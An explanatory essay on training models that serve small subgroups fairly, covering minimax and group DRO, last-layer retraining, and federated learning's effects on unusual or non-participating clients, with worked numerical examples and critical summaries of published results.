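A developer who wants to close a subgroup gap can collect better data or change what training aims for. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) aims for the lowest average loss, so each group counts in proportion to its size. The minimax objective judges a model by the group where it does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $R_g$ for its risk on group $g$.

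### What minimax protects and what it costs

Suppose a model must predict one number for everybody. The right number is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the other 10%, and the loss is squared error.

| Objective | Prediction | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Minimax | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

ERM picks the population average. Minimax picks 5, because moving in either direction would push one group's loss above 25.

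In return, the developer gets a guarantee that holds for any mix of the two groups, because the risk on a mix is a weighted average of the groups' risks and can't exceed the larger one. With minimax's prediction of 5, the loss stays at 25 however the groups' shares change. With ERM's prediction of 1, the loss is $1+80p$, where $p$ is the minority's share, so ERM does better when $p$ is below 30%. Someone who cares only about average loss and expects the minority to stay near 10% has no reason to use minimax.

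The guarantee holds for any reweighting of the known groups, but not for a new group or a change within a group. A third group whose right number was 20 would have a loss of 225. If the minority's right number drifted from 10 to 12, its loss would rise from 25 to 49.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) defends minimax with John Rawls's theory of justice. It treats accuracy as a resource to distribute and applies Rawls's difference principle, which favours whatever makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

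One objection is that minimax achieves equality here by making most people worse off. In a population of 100, it lowers the loss of ten people by 56 each and raises the loss of the other ninety by 24 each. A defender can reply that minimax doesn't require equality, since it ranks losses of 25 and 1 as better than losses of 26 and 26. But it ranks losses of 25 and 1 the same as losses of 25 and 25, so it can select a model that is needlessly worse for the better-off group. Developers can avoid this by choosing the model with the lowest average loss among those that tie on the worst group.

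Noise is a harder problem. Suppose the minority's numbers scatter around 10 with a variance of 20, which adds 20 to that group's loss whatever the model predicts. Minimax then moves the prediction from 5 to 6, where both groups have a loss of 36. The majority's loss rises by 11 because of errors in the minority group that no model could remove.

These conflicts arise because the model has to make the same prediction for everyone. If the inputs distinguished the two groups, a flexible model could predict 0 for one and 10 for the other. Large neural networks are often closer to this case, so training for the worst-off group may lower their average accuracy by only a few points.

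### Group distributionally robust optimisation

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* introduced a practical way to train large networks for this objective, using group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Every training example needs a group label, although the model doesn't receive the group as an input. The algorithm keeps one weight per group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

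1. Measure the model's current loss on each group, in practice from a small sample.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss.

In the example without noise, training starts from ERM's prediction of 1 and weights of 90% for the majority and 10% for the minority, with step sizes of 0.01 for the weights and 0.1 for the prediction. The minority's loss starts at 81, so its weight rises to 20% after one round and 35% after two, while the prediction moves to 1.2 and then 1.6. The minority's weight overshoots to 77%, then falls as the majority's loss grows. Eventually the weights settle at 50% each and the prediction at 5.

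The paper proves that its algorithm converges when the loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck at a local minimum worse than the global one. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

### Why large networks also need regularisation

A large network can fit every training example, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. The performance gap between groups then appears only on new data. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, a network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new images of them.

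Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* tested both early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, and a strong penalty on large parameters. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
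|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group is pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first even though it contains a negation word, which usually signals a contradiction in this dataset.

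Early stopping helped group DRO on all three datasets but made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. A network that can't fit everything has to get some training examples wrong, and ERM sacrifices the small groups. On Waterbirds, early-stopped ERM was right on 7.1% of the training images in its worst group, against 74.2% for group DRO. The cost in average test accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points. The strong penalty worked about as well on the image datasets, but didn't help on MultiNLI. (The paper describes group DRO without extra regularisation as no better than ERM. Its own Waterbirds figures, 76.9% against 60.0%, don't fit that description.)

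Even with the strong regularisation penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group, which has only 56 training images, was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The paper therefore proposes adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and the developer tunes $C$. For Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training gives more weight to the group whose training score is least reliable.

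### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

A simpler approach is to fix equal weights for all groups in advance. In the noiseless example, this also predicts 5. When the minority's numbers are noisy, equal weighting still predicts 5, while minimax predicts 6. Equal weighting therefore doesn't raise the majority's loss because of the minority's noise, but it doesn't minimise the worst group's loss either.

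Resampling has a similar effect to reweighting. Repeating images from the smallest Waterbirds group until it matches the largest means showing each of the smallest group's 56 images about 62 times. Cutting every group to 56 images instead leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Neither reweighting nor repetition prevents memorisation, because a network that fits every example has almost no loss under any weights.

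*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes deep feature reweighting, a method that needs less computation. The early layers of a network turn an image into numbers called features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. A developer trains the whole network with ERM, freezes all but the last layer, and refits it on held-out data with equally sized groups. If the features include a bird's shape and its background, refitting reduces the weight on the background because it no longer predicts the label in the balanced data.

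The method relies on the network having already learned the useful features. If it never learned to represent the bird's shape, refitting the last layer can't add that feature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ProME* that ERM networks can retain useful features even when their worst-group accuracy is poor.

Wang and colleagues use this observation to choose between copies of a network saved at different points in training. A copy that does badly may do well after its last layer is refitted, so they refit the last layer of every copy before comparing them. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to group labels. However, they took the figures for competing methods from earlier papers with different experimental procedures, which could account for some of the three-point lead.

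### When nobody has labelled the groups

Many datasets have no group labels, so some methods try to infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. When the first model relies on a spurious correlation, many of its errors come from the groups where the correlation fails. GEORGE clusters the examples in each class by their features, then runs group DRO on the clusters. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) estimates the missing group labels from a small set of examples that have them.

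*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels for the training set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| JTT | No | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| SSA | No | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6% | 89.3% |

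SSA performs nearly as well as group DRO without group labels for the training set, but it still needs a smaller set that has them. Developers also usually tune all of these methods by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels too.

Hashimoto and colleagues go further and bound the loss of groups that nobody has identified. They train against every distribution $Q$ within a certain distance of the training distribution $P$:

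$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r)=\sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell],\qquad D(Q\|P)=\int\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2 dP$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $D$ measures how unevenly $Q$ reweights the population. If the smallest group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population and the developer sets $r=(1/\alpha-1)^2$, no group's risk can exceed $R_{\text{dro}}$. For a share of 10%, $r$ is 81. In the noiseless example, this method also predicts 5, without any record of who belongs to which group.

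The bound is tightest when losses differ much more between groups than within them. Otherwise the method may concentrate on hard or faulty examples that don't form a meaningful group. If 1% of the records contained errors, a radius of 81 would allow distributions in which those records made up 91% of the data. Methods such as JTT have a similar weakness because mislabelled examples also count as model errors.

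Hashimoto and colleagues also studied users who leave. In one simulation, two groups of equal size start with similar accuracy, and users quit in proportion to the errors they experience. When one group becomes slightly smaller by chance, ERM starts to favour the larger one. After 500 rounds of retraining, the smaller group has almost disappeared. Their method prevented this kind of decline in their simulations. It also raised minority users' satisfaction in an experiment with paid online workers using a text autocomplete system.

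### Comparisons across many datasets

Most of the results so far come from datasets with one known spurious correlation. On the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0% but did not outperform ERM on the other nine datasets.

This pattern fits the guarantee fairly well. The toxic-comment task is the only one of the ten with a pure subpopulation shift. The tumour task tests on a new hospital and the satellite task tests on later years, so even perfect protection against a change in the mix of groups would not cover the whole shift. On toxic comments, the model still misclassified 30% of the worst group.

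For *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 models in total. They tried 16 random settings for each method, picked the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. They also distinguished four kinds of subpopulation shift:

- a spurious correlation between an attribute and the label
- attribute imbalance, where an attribute such as a particular background is rare in training
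- class imbalance, where a label is rare in training
- attribute generalisation, where an attribute appears in testing but never in training

When group labels were missing from both the training and validation data, the methods improved on ERM only under spurious correlations and class imbalance. This may be partly because methods designed for groups treated each class as a group in this setting. Giving more weight to a rare class can make up for having few examples of that class, but not for having few examples with an attribute that appears in every class.

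Group labels also matter for choosing a model after training. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing a model by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by more than 20 points. They found that choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs class labels but not group labels, was surprisingly effective. This should work best when the difficult group makes up much of one class. If a model is slightly worse for one demographic group in every class, the worst-class score may barely change.

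Higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision (also called positive predictive value). In the earlier illness example, lowering the threshold for group B to detect more ill people cut precision from 74% to 37%. Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision in their experiments, so a developer who reports only worst-group accuracy could miss a serious drop in precision.

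### Which examples to collect

Developers who can collect more data often aim for equal numbers from every group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is necessary, using a mathematical model with four groups, defined by a label and one other attribute, in which each feature follows a bell curve. The researchers calculated accuracy on balanced test data for 117,649 different training mixes. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and the best tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. When minority examples are expensive to collect, a developer may therefore be able to stop well short of balance.

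The same model also predicts which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest. In experiments on images and text, changing the mix this way improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal groups. The evidence is encouraging but selective, because Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes where their theory predicted a large advantage. They also used their own subsets and synthetic versions of standard datasets.

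Their resampling results need checking. For ordinary undersampling, they report an average accuracy across groups of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%, but an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

They also replaced the balanced data in last-layer retraining with an unbalanced mix and reported that worst-group accuracy held up on Waterbirds and CelebA. With balanced data, their version of last-layer retraining scored 87.5% on CelebA, nearly seven points above the figure in the earlier table. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

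### Changes inside a small group

Group DRO assumes that a group's training examples are representative of that group in deployment. This is less likely to hold when the group has only 56 training images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested the assumption by splitting CelebA so that the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all wore them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

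The paper's own method adds a step to group DRO that shifts an example's features slightly in a direction that raises the loss before each update, so the model also has to handle slightly different examples. It allows larger shifts for smaller groups. Worst-group accuracy rose to 72.1% on the altered CelebA, and from 91.7% to 93.7% on a version of Waterbirds that swapped waterfowl for seabirds in the smallest group.

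These gains were measured on shifts that the researchers built themselves, and replacing every member of a group with a different kind is a severe test. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method that alters the training examples instead of their features and penalises large alterations. With either method, the developer has to decide how much change to prepare for, because too little leaves the group exposed and too much trains the model to handle examples that will never occur.

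### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many tables, then makes predictions for rows in a new table by comparing them with labelled rows from the same table. One such model, TabPFN, can do badly on small groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a table in which two majority groups together made up 90% of the training rows. On test data with groups of equal size, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups and was about 31% on the worst group.

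A similar simulation measured how much each prediction relied on labelled rows from the same group. The share was 97% for a typical majority row but 23% for a typical minority row, so the model predicted minority outcomes largely from other groups' rows.

Their remedy combines group inference with group DRO. They cluster the rows within each class, treat the clusters as groups, and train only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), which control how strongly each labelled row affects a prediction. In the simulation, the typical minority row's reliance on its own group rose from 23% to 56%.

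Across five public datasets, the new method raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 48.0%. The new method also raised mean accuracy over the groups from 73.8% to 79.3%. The datasets and group definitions come from earlier work, but Kim and colleagues ran the method and nearly all the comparisons themselves, so the results still need independent replication.

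The gains didn't extend to every population. On census data used to predict income, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. It also fell, from 71.9% to 66.4%, for a model trained on Massachusetts data and tested on Michigan data. The original model already did relatively well in both cases that got worse. A developer would need some group labels to notice such a fall, even though the method trains without them.

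## Federated clients that differ from the average

Group DRO needs a measured loss for every group, which is easy to get when all the data are in one place. In federated learning, the data stay on the clients. A group may be a single phone with a few hundred messages that the server training the model never sees. The standard training method minimises an average of the clients' losses, so a client with unusual data may get a worse model than it could have trained alone.

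### Federated averaging, round by round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients splits its own examples into small batches and trains the model on them by gradient descent, for one or more passes.
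3. The clients send back their new parameters, but not their data.
4. The server averages the parameters, with weights proportional to each client's number of examples. The result is the model for the next round.

Clients take many training steps between rounds of averaging because phones compute quickly but have slow connections and usually take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, the extra local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

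Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can easily produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on a separate set of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but had a lower loss than either network when they started from the same ones. Federated averaging relies on this shared starting point, since all clients in a round start from the same model.

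With $n_k$ examples on client $k$, $n$ examples in total and $F_k(w)$ for the average loss on client $k$, the objective is

$$f(w)=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$$

This is the familiar mixture of groups, with each client weighted by its share of the data. If nine phones hold 100 messages each and a tenth phone holds 9,100, that phone has 91% of the weight. With batches of 20, one pass also takes 455 steps on that phone and only 5 on each of the others, so its copy of the model can move much further before the server averages the copies.

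### Clients that are rarely available

The formula assumes that every client is equally likely to take part, but availability often depends on who the user is. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, who probably plug in their phones at different times. The time of day when a server runs its rounds can therefore affect which dialect the model learns.

Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, work out what happens when the server doesn't know how often each client is available and gives equal weight to every update it receives. If $M$ clients take part in each round, client $i$ has a weight of

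$$p_i=\frac{P(\text{client } i \text{ takes part})}{M}$$

Suppose one of five clients takes part in each round. Three clients each have a 30% chance of taking part, and two have a 5% chance each. The two rare clients are 40% of the population but have 10% of the weight. If the server also weights clients by how much data they have, the two effects roughly multiply, so a client with ten times the data and six times the availability of another counts about sixty times as much.

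Rahimi and Kalogerias propose giving extra weight to batches with high loss, an idea related to minimax training. They tested it on 30 simulated clients, each with at most two classes of image, and made the three clients with the rarest classes take part only occasionally. On photographs of clothing, the method gave those three clients much better results than plain averaging did. But it can multiply a client's weight only by a limited factor. If that factor is 10, a client with 0.1% of the weight can reach at most 1%, and a client that never takes part stays at zero. Their convergence proof covers only convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

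### How clients' data differ

Covariate, label and concept shift can all occur between clients. In handwriting recognition, where each client is a person, the differences might look like this:

| Difference between clients | Example | Can one model be right for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | An accountant writes more digits than other people | Mostly, except on ambiguous characters |
| Input differences | People write the same letters in different styles | Yes, if the model is flexible enough |
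| Differing label relations | The same stroke is a 1 from one person and a 7 from another | Not unless the input reveals who wrote it |

Label skew matters for ambiguous characters because a smudge that could be a zero or a letter O is more likely to be a zero if an accountant wrote it.

Clients in next-word prediction differ in all these ways. People write about different subjects in different styles, and they finish the same phrase differently. After "see you at the", one person usually types "gym" and another "office". The preceding words only partly reveal who is typing, so more data from other users can't fully settle which word to predict.

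### Client drift

Differences between clients also interfere with training. Suppose two clients share a model with a single parameter $w$. Client A's loss is $w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$, and client B's is $4(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w=10$. The average of their losses is lowest at $w=8$, where it is 40.

Suppose the model is already at 8. If each client takes one gradient step of size 0.05, A moves to 7.2 and B to 8.8, and their average is still 8. If each takes ten steps, A gets to 2.79 and B to 9.99, and the average falls to 6.39. Their first steps are equally large, but B's steps shrink quickly as it approaches 10, while A's shrink more slowly. After further rounds the model settles at 6.04, where the average loss is 49.6. With many more local steps per round, it would settle near 5, halfway between A's and B's optimal values.

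Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. They prove that it can slow federated averaging even if every client takes part in every round and computes each step from all of its data. Smaller local steps reduce drift, but training then needs more rounds.

Their algorithm, SCAFFOLD, corrects each local step. Each client stores an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient, the server stores the average $c$ of these estimates, and the client adds $c-c_i$ to every gradient it computes. In the example, the gradients at $w=8$ are 16 for A and −16 for B, so their average is zero. A therefore subtracts 16, changing its gradient from $2w$ to $2(w-8)$, and B adds 16, changing its gradient from $8(w-10)$ to $8(w-8)$. Both clients now move towards 8 however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as the one that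 makes each client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum.

A client updates its estimate only when it takes part in training, so clients that rarely take part have old estimates. In Rahimi and Kalogerias's clothing experiment, SCAFFOLD did well on average but much worse on the three least active clients. SCAFFOLD also roughly doubles the amount of data each client sends.

Even a perfect correction for drift only gets the model to the lowest average loss across clients. In the example, removing the drift raises client A's loss from 36.5 to 64, though A could have reached zero by training alone.

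### When a client gains by joining

A client that trains alone gets a model fitted to its own data, but it may have very few examples. Joining a federation lets it also benefit from other clients' examples, which may not resemble its own.

Suppose ten clients, each with $n$ examples, estimate the mean of their own data. Individual examples have a variance of 100. The true mean is 0 for nine clients and 10 for the tenth. The shared estimate is the average over all ten, which we can take as exactly 1. A client's loss is the expected squared error of the estimate it uses.

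| | Shared estimate | Local estimate | Better off alone with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine typical clients | 1 | $100/n$ | More than 100 examples |
| One odd client | 81 | $100/n$ | 2 examples or more |

With 20 examples per client, a local estimate has an error of 5. Using it instead of the shared estimate would make the typical clients' error five times as large but reduce the odd client's from 81 to 5. The shared estimate also has sampling noise, with a variance of $10/n$. Including this noise lowers the typical clients' threshold from 100 examples to 90 and leaves the odd client's at 2.

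The other nine clients would also benefit if the odd client left, because their shared estimate would then be 0 and their loss would fall from 1 to 0.

However, an odd client may not know that it is odd. The shared estimate's error averages 9 across the ten clients, so a client that doesn't know which kind it is would expect to gain by joining if it had 11 examples or fewer. An odd client with 2 to 11 examples could therefore reasonably choose to join and end up with a larger error than its own estimate would have given.

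Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analyse this kind of decision. In their model, each client knows how many examples it has but not how far it is from the average. Let $\mu_e$ be the average variance of examples within a client and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true means between clients. If $M$ clients with $n$ examples each share one estimate, the expected squared error is

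$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn}+\sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as more clients join. The second term comes from differences between clients and grows as more join. A client that trains alone has an error of $\mu_e/n$, so joining reduces its error when $n$ is below $\mu_e/\sigma^2$, regardless of how many clients there are.

With $\mu_e=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, that threshold is 10 examples. Three clients with 5 examples each have an error of 2 alone and 1.3 together. With 25 examples each, they have an error of 0.4 alone and 0.8 together.

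Clients of unequal size can disagree about who should join. Suppose two clients have 5 examples each and a third has 25. If all three share an estimate, the error is 1.55 for each small client and 0.41 for the large one. If the large client leaves, these errors fall slightly, to 1.5 and 0.4. The large client contributed 25 of the 35 examples, which pulled the weighted average towards its own mean.

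These calculations apply to estimating a single number. A neural network can give different outputs for different inputs, so one shared model may fit unusual clients better than one shared mean would. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many real clients would do better training alone.

### Shared and local models in practice

In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a shared model to predict the next word for 80,000 Reddit users, each with 150 to 500 posts from one month. They compared it with a separate model trained on each user's posts alone, testing both on the last tenth of that user's posts. They also divided CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 simulated clients.

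The experiments used three methods to combine client updates. The first was plain averaging. The second was differential privacy, in which the server shrinks large updates and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one user. The third was taking the median of the updates, which protects the model against malicious clients.

| How the server combines updates | Reddit users better off alone | Simulated clients better off alone |
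|---|---|---|
| Average | 7,377 (9.22%) | 1 of 100 |
| Average with differential privacy | 16,931 (21.16%) | 11 of 100 |
| Median | 41,720 (52.15%) | 34 of 100 |

In the ten-client example, using the median instead of the mean harms the unusual client. The median of nine zeros and a ten is 0, so that client's squared error rises from 81 to 100, while each other client's falls from 1 to 0. Updates from honest but unusual users can look like malicious updates, so a method that limits the influence of malicious users also limits the influence of these honest ones.

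On Reddit, the median lowered average accuracy by only 2.81 percentage points, yet the share of users whose local model was more accurate than the shared one rose from 9% to 52%. For many users, the shared model must therefore have been only slightly better than their local one. With such small margins and only 15 to 50 test posts per user, chance probably put some users in the wrong group, so the exact percentages are fragile. The shared model was also small by current standards, and a stronger one could beat more of the local models.

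Federated learning has produced large average gains in production systems. Google adopted it early for its Gboard phone keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a next-word model trained for five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was correct 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older model based on counts of word sequences. It matched a similar neural network trained on a server, and beat both in live tests with users. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) also reports better search suggestions in Gboard.

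These results are good evidence that federated learning works for the average user, but they can't show how many users do worse. The older model also served everybody, so beating it doesn't show that the federated model would beat a local one. Google has since added differential privacy to Gboard's federated training (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*), so Yu and colleagues' results on differential privacy may be relevant here. The effect on individual users would depend on how much noise Google adds and how many users take part.

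### Clients that never take part

Many people use a shared model without contributing to its training. Yuan and colleagues distinguish two reasons such a model may do worse in use than in training. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between the model's loss on the training examples and its expected loss on new examples from the same clients. The participation gap is the difference in expected loss between clients that took part in training and clients that did not.

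Measuring both gaps takes a three-way split of the data:

1. Set aside some of the clients, for example 20%, as non-participants.
2. Within each remaining client, set aside some of the examples, again perhaps 20%, for validation.
3. Train on everything that is left, then score the model on the training examples, the validation examples and the non-participants.

Setting aside only clients would mix the two gaps together, and setting aside only examples would miss the participation gap altogether.

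| Dataset | Training examples | New examples, same clients | New clients | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST-10) | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters (EMNIST-62) | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
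| Next word in StackOverflow posts | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 |

The participation gap is small compared with most other losses in this field. On CIFAR-100, it is 3.0 points, while the out-of-sample gap is 42.6 points. A small gap can still matter when accuracy is high. On handwritten digits, the error rate rises from 0.4% for participants to 1.1% for nonparticipants.

The gap comes from sampling only some of the clients, so it tends to shrink as more take part. Federated training isn't the cause, because the gap on CIFAR-100 was still 4.3 points when Yuan and colleagues pooled the same participants' data and trained in the ordinary way. On handwritten digits, they also kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how many clients supplied it. Taking 8 images each from 80% of the clients gave better accuracy than 128 each from 5% of them, even on new images from the clients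 used in training.

A client might see its incentive to contribute in the participation gap, which measures how much better the shared model performs for clients that help train it than for clients that only use it. Yu and colleagues instead measure how much better the shared model performs than a local one. On StackOverflow, the average user would lose only 0.3 points by using the shared model without helping to train it.

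### The least accurate clients

Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy across clients has a longer lower tail among those that did not take part in training. On handwritten digits, accuracy at the 5th percentile was 100% for participating clients and 91.7% for non-participating clients.

That is the clearest example in their results. One mistake in 12 digits gives a person a score of 91.7%, so even there the difference could be a single image. The 5th-percentile figures on CIFAR-100 were 46.9% for participants and 46.4% for non-participants, and on StackOverflow they were 20.1% and 20.0%. CIFAR-100 had only 20 non-participants, too few to estimate the tail well.

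Accuracy varied much more between individual clients than between those that took part in training and those that did not. Among StackOverflow participants, it ranged from 20.1% at the 5th percentile to 31.0% at the 95th, a spread of 10.9 points, while the participation gap was 0.3 points.

The Amazon task in WILDS shows a similar spread. A model predicts a product review's star rating from its text, and Koh and colleagues tested it on reviewers who were not in the training set. Accuracy was 71.9% on average and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

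Chance alone would produce some spread. If the model were equally accurate for everyone and each person had 75 test reviews, the person at the 10th percentile would score about 65%. The remaining 11 points would reflect real differences between people. Some of these differences may come from rating habits, since one customer gives five stars where another, equally pleased, gives four. Personalisation, which adapts the model with a client's own data, might reveal which habit a new customer has, but more reviews from other people would not.

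### Simulated clients can hide the problem

Researchers often lack data from real clients, so they split an ordinary dataset among artificial clients. A common method gives each client a different mix of labels and then draws its images at random from each class, so it simulates only label skew.

When Yuan and colleagues divided the handwritten digits this way, they found almost no participation gap, even though the clients' label mixes differed more than those of the real writers did. This is probably because all the artificial clients draw their examples of each digit from the same pool. Once a few hundred clients have taken part, a new one brings different proportions of digits but no new handwriting, whereas a real new client brings a new way of writing all ten digits. New clients that differ only in their label mix are therefore close to a subpopulation shift, while real ones are closer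 to domain generalisation.

Yuan and colleagues therefore built artificial clients by grouping images that a pretrained network represents similarly, which restored a participation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR figures in the table come from these clients, so the 3.0-point gap on CIFAR-100 depends partly on how they grouped the images. The handwriting and StackOverflow results come from real people and are better evidence of how large the gap is in practice.

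Even the experiments with real people chose the non-participants at random. In deployment, people may be absent because they have old phones, poor connections or no wi-fi, and they may also write differently from participants. The participation gap could then be larger than in any of these experiments, and recruiting more clients of the usual kind would do little to shrink it.

### Whether pretrained models help unusual clients

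Naseer and Shoaib (2026) report in *When More Parameters Hurt* that pretraining on a large body of general text can hurt clients with few or unusual examples, even though a pretrained model might need less from each client. They divided news articles among ten simulated clients and compared TextCNN, a small network trained from scratch, with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with 66 million parameters.

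| Dataset and label skew | Model | Average accuracy | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, extreme | TextCNN | 86.6% | 54.5% |
| News, extreme | DistilBERT | 80.8% | 30.7% |
| News, very mild | TextCNN | 97.8% | 94.7% |
| News, very mild | DistilBERT | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Tweets, extreme | TextCNN | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| Tweets, extreme | DistilBERT | 61.7% | 18.6% |

When the news data was extremely skewed across clients, one client had 118 training articles and another had 34,742. The pretrained model did much worse on the worst-off news client, but it did better on tweets. Naseer and Shoaib suggest that DistilBERT's general language knowledge was more useful for tweets. That is possible, but with ten clients and only one random seed, the reversal could equally be luck.

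The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because TextCNN made five passes over each client's data per round, while DistilBERT made one and used a different optimiser. The text gives TextCNN's worst-client accuracy on news as 32.2% in one place and 54.5% in another, but 32.2% is the gap between the average and the worst client.

Naseer and Shoaib may also have scored DistilBERT and TextCNN differently. They say they scored each client on a common test set, restricted to the classes in that client's training data. If every client has all four classes, every client gets the same score and the gap must be zero. DistilBERT's gap under very mild skew is exactly zero, but TextCNN's is 3.1 points on the same division of the data. In any case, clients that share a test set differ only in their labels, so the experiment doesn't test how the models perform for people who write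 differently.

Koh and colleagues also used DistilBERT in the Amazon test, and its accuracy still varied widely between real reviewers. Pretraining therefore didn't remove these differences, but without a matching model trained from scratch, the result can't show whether pretraining made them larger or smaller.

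## Adapting a shared model to clients that differ

In the ten-client example, the odd client's true mean is 10 and the others' is 0, so the shared estimate of 1 gives the odd client a squared error of 81. A developer can keep a single model but train it to treat clients more evenly, which could move the estimate as far as 5 and give every client a squared error of 25. Alternatively, the developer can let the clients' models differ, so that the odd client can get a better estimate without making anyone else's worse.

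### Training for an unknown mix of clients

The people who use a finished model may be a different mix from those whose phones happened to be available for training. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, therefore train for the worst mix in a set $\Lambda$ that the developer chooses:

$$\min_w\ \max_{p\in\Lambda}\ \sum_k p_k F_k(w)$$

Here $F_k(w)$ is the loss on client $k$ and $p_k$ is its weight. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible mix, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the objective becomes the minimax objective with clients as groups. A smaller $\Lambda$ protects the worst-off client less but raises the other clients' error less. If no client's weight can exceed 20% in the ten-client example, the estimate moves to 2 instead of 5, and the error is 64 for the odd client and 4 for each of the others. Recent work such as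 *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still assumes an unknown mixture of this kind.

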